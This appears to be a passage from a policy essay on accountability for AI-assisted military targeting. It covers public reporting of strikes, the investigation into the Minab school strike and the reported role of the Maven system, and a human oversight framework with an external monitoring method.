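The public cannot attend a mission or read its logs, so it depends on others to ask questions on its behalf. Parliaments have the most power to do this, because they can summon officials, withhold money and change the law. Verdiesen's (2024) doctoral thesis on oversight of autonomous weapons draws on Dutch practice, in which the government evaluates a finished mission for parliament and publishes the result, including how often its forces used their weapons. After each use of a weapon, Dutch forces also file a report that goes through the military police to the public prosecutor, so a lawyer outside the chain of command can learn of a strike even if nobody complains.

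For each strike, a useful public report would give the date, the place, the number of dead and injured, how the staff obtained and checked those figures, and whether a person had approved that particular target.

The United States built much of a system for reporting and responding to civilian harm, then weakened it. In 2017 Congress ordered the Pentagon to report every year on civilian casualties from its operations, and in 2022 the department adopted a plan for preventing and responding to civilian harm. By March 2026, Rona wrote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had "eviscerated" the programme that carried out this work and dismissed legal advisers. Such cuts can lower the published figures even when the forces do the same harm. If investigators confirm one allegation in five, an office that examines 100 allegations will report 20 incidents, while an office with staff to examine only 40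 will report eight.

Journalists and victims often supply evidence that the military lacks. A family knows who was in the house, and a reporter can compare satellite pictures from different years, but neither can see what the operator saw. A command centre can help them by naming an office that accepts outside evidence, telling families within a fixed time whether it is investigating, and giving reasons when it rejects a claim.

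Secrecy limits how fully a commander can answer, sometimes for good reason, since some data would help an enemy build better decoys. But an enemy gains little from learning that a survey was three weeks old or that nobody checked a list. A parliamentary committee with security clearance can read the whole report, while the public receives a version without the sensitive parts.

### The school in Minab

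On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* states that the building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, but that by 2016 the Iranians had walled it off and turned it into a school. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT.

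People choose a Tomahawk's target, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. It is still the most important current test of accountability for targeting with AI. Senior American officials said that the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and supports decisions, had helped them identify the most important targets in Iran and choose weapons to use against them (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

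Officials disclosed little on the record. In March the Pentagon announced an investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM, the headquarters running the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said its forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that people made the decision to strike, according to the aggregator Particle News. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In September the military had still not formally acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting.

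Most of what the public knows came from unnamed sources. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, and a US official and another source told The Washington Post (2026) much the same. The probable cause was old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had carried repeated warnings to recheck outdated information, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency".

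Accounts conflict over AI's role in the Minab school strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view. By September, Bloomberg's sources were listing overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staffing cuts, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), from a newsletter strongly opposed to the administration. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

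These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. People failed to update a database, software passed the old entry on, and reviewers who saw only that entry had little reason to doubt it. People were responsible for the database, the pace of the work and the reliance on the software, so whether to blame "humans or AI" is a poor question. If CNN's sources are right, the platform had even given the correct warning, and accountability depends on who allowed staff to pass over it.

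Many people sought answers about the Minab school attack. Within a month, Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, had proposed specific questions for the investigators. Amnesty International wanted an impartial, independent and transparent inquiry that covered how the military had gathered its intelligence. On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand called for the findings within a week, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Decoder reports that when journalists asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about flaws in the databases it oversees, a spokesperson referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

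On 23 October the Pentagon's report was still unpublished, and there was no official answer to these questions:

- Who approved the school as a target, how old was the picture they used, and how long did they have?
- Who decided that staff could pass over the warnings, and for how many other targets?
- What did Maven show the reviewers about the age of its information?

There are reasons to be patient with the investigation. Lawfire's *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026) points out that American forces struck more than 13,660 targets in the war, and defends the choice of an outside general as a step towards independence. An official told CNN that CENTCOM had received the findings in April but needed to look further, because the failures went back years and might involve several layers of mistakes. The number of targets is a good reason for a long inquiry, but a weaker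 reason for confidence in the other strikes. One known error does not establish an error rate unless someone has checked the other strikes, any of which could have depended on an equally old entry.

The delay became harder to defend in October. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Voters judge a government's conduct of a war, but they can impose consequences only on election day, so even a complete report published a week later would come too late for them to act on it. The military's inquiry into the Kunduz hospital attack, though flawed, was public within seven months.

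Lawyers have had to judge the strike from outside. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and Rona considers a breach of that duty almost certain if nobody inspected the site. The United Nations mission went further, finding grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A trial is unlikely for now because neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and Rona sees no prospect of an American prosecution under the present administration, although a later one could still bring charges. Rona thinks those who set the policies face the greatest legal risk, since whoever launched the missile probably had no reason to think the order unlawful.

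CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir have meanwhile made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World, so that it can reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian from military use. Maven still cannot correct the databases themselves. The changes may well save lives, but more warnings will not help much if staff dismissed earlier ones because they were rushed. Without the report, nobody outside the military can tell whether the changes fix what went wrong.

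### Finding where accountability breaks down

Verdiesen, with Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, developed the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, which offers a way to locate such failures. It divides control into three layers and three periods, giving nine places to look for them.

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | A mandate, and clear rules on who answers to whom | Independent oversight of the operation | A review that can demand an account and impose sanctions |
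| Human | Limits, training and rules of engagement | People who understand the weapon and can direct it | People who examine what it did and account for it |
| Technical | The right instructions to the weapon | Feedback that keeps its behaviour close to its goal | Output that people can check and understand |

Accountability can fail in any layer. The system may keep no retrievable information, the people responsible may lack the skill or motive to interpret it, or they may be able to explain what happened but no institution makes them. On the reported facts, the main failures over Minab were human and institutional. People passed over the warnings they had, and those who demanded an explanation could not compel one.

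Autonomous weapons leave two gaps in the framework, both in the middle column. The first is that no independent institution oversees an operation while it is under way. Armed forces have a targeting process for that period, but they run it themselves. The second is that nobody directs the weapon's particular actions once it is choosing its targets. This is true of a munition without a radio link. The invented mission's consent mode closes most of the second gap but does not add independent oversight.

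To close the gaps, Verdiesen uses the Glass Box method, which checks a system's behaviour without requiring anyone to understand its inner workings. In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into something observable. "Spare the sick and wounded" might become "no strike within 160 metres of a listed clinic". In the observation stage, a monitor compares the system's behaviour with these requirements. An officer outside the chain of command could follow the invented mission this way, checking only whether the munitions stay inside the area, whether the survey is under half an hour old, whether a person approved each dive and whether the count has reached four. The officer would have to report a broken limit while there was still time to stop, but would not need to second-guess the commander's judgement.

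Such a monitor can check only what people have made measurable, and only against the data it has. If the officer's list of protected sites came from the same database that still described the Minab school as a military building, every check on that target would have passed. Independent oversight during a mission therefore needs its own sources, such as recent satellite images or lists from aid organisations, as well as its own staff.

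Verdiesen's framework also shows a weak connection between reviewing one mission and setting the mandate for the next. Reviews seldom change the mandate, partly because the United Nations or NATO writes it while national governments carry out the reviews. A commander can connect the two on a smaller scale. Each request to launch could list the mistaken strikes since the last mission, the cause of each and what has changed, and headquarters could refuse any request that doesn't state what has changed.
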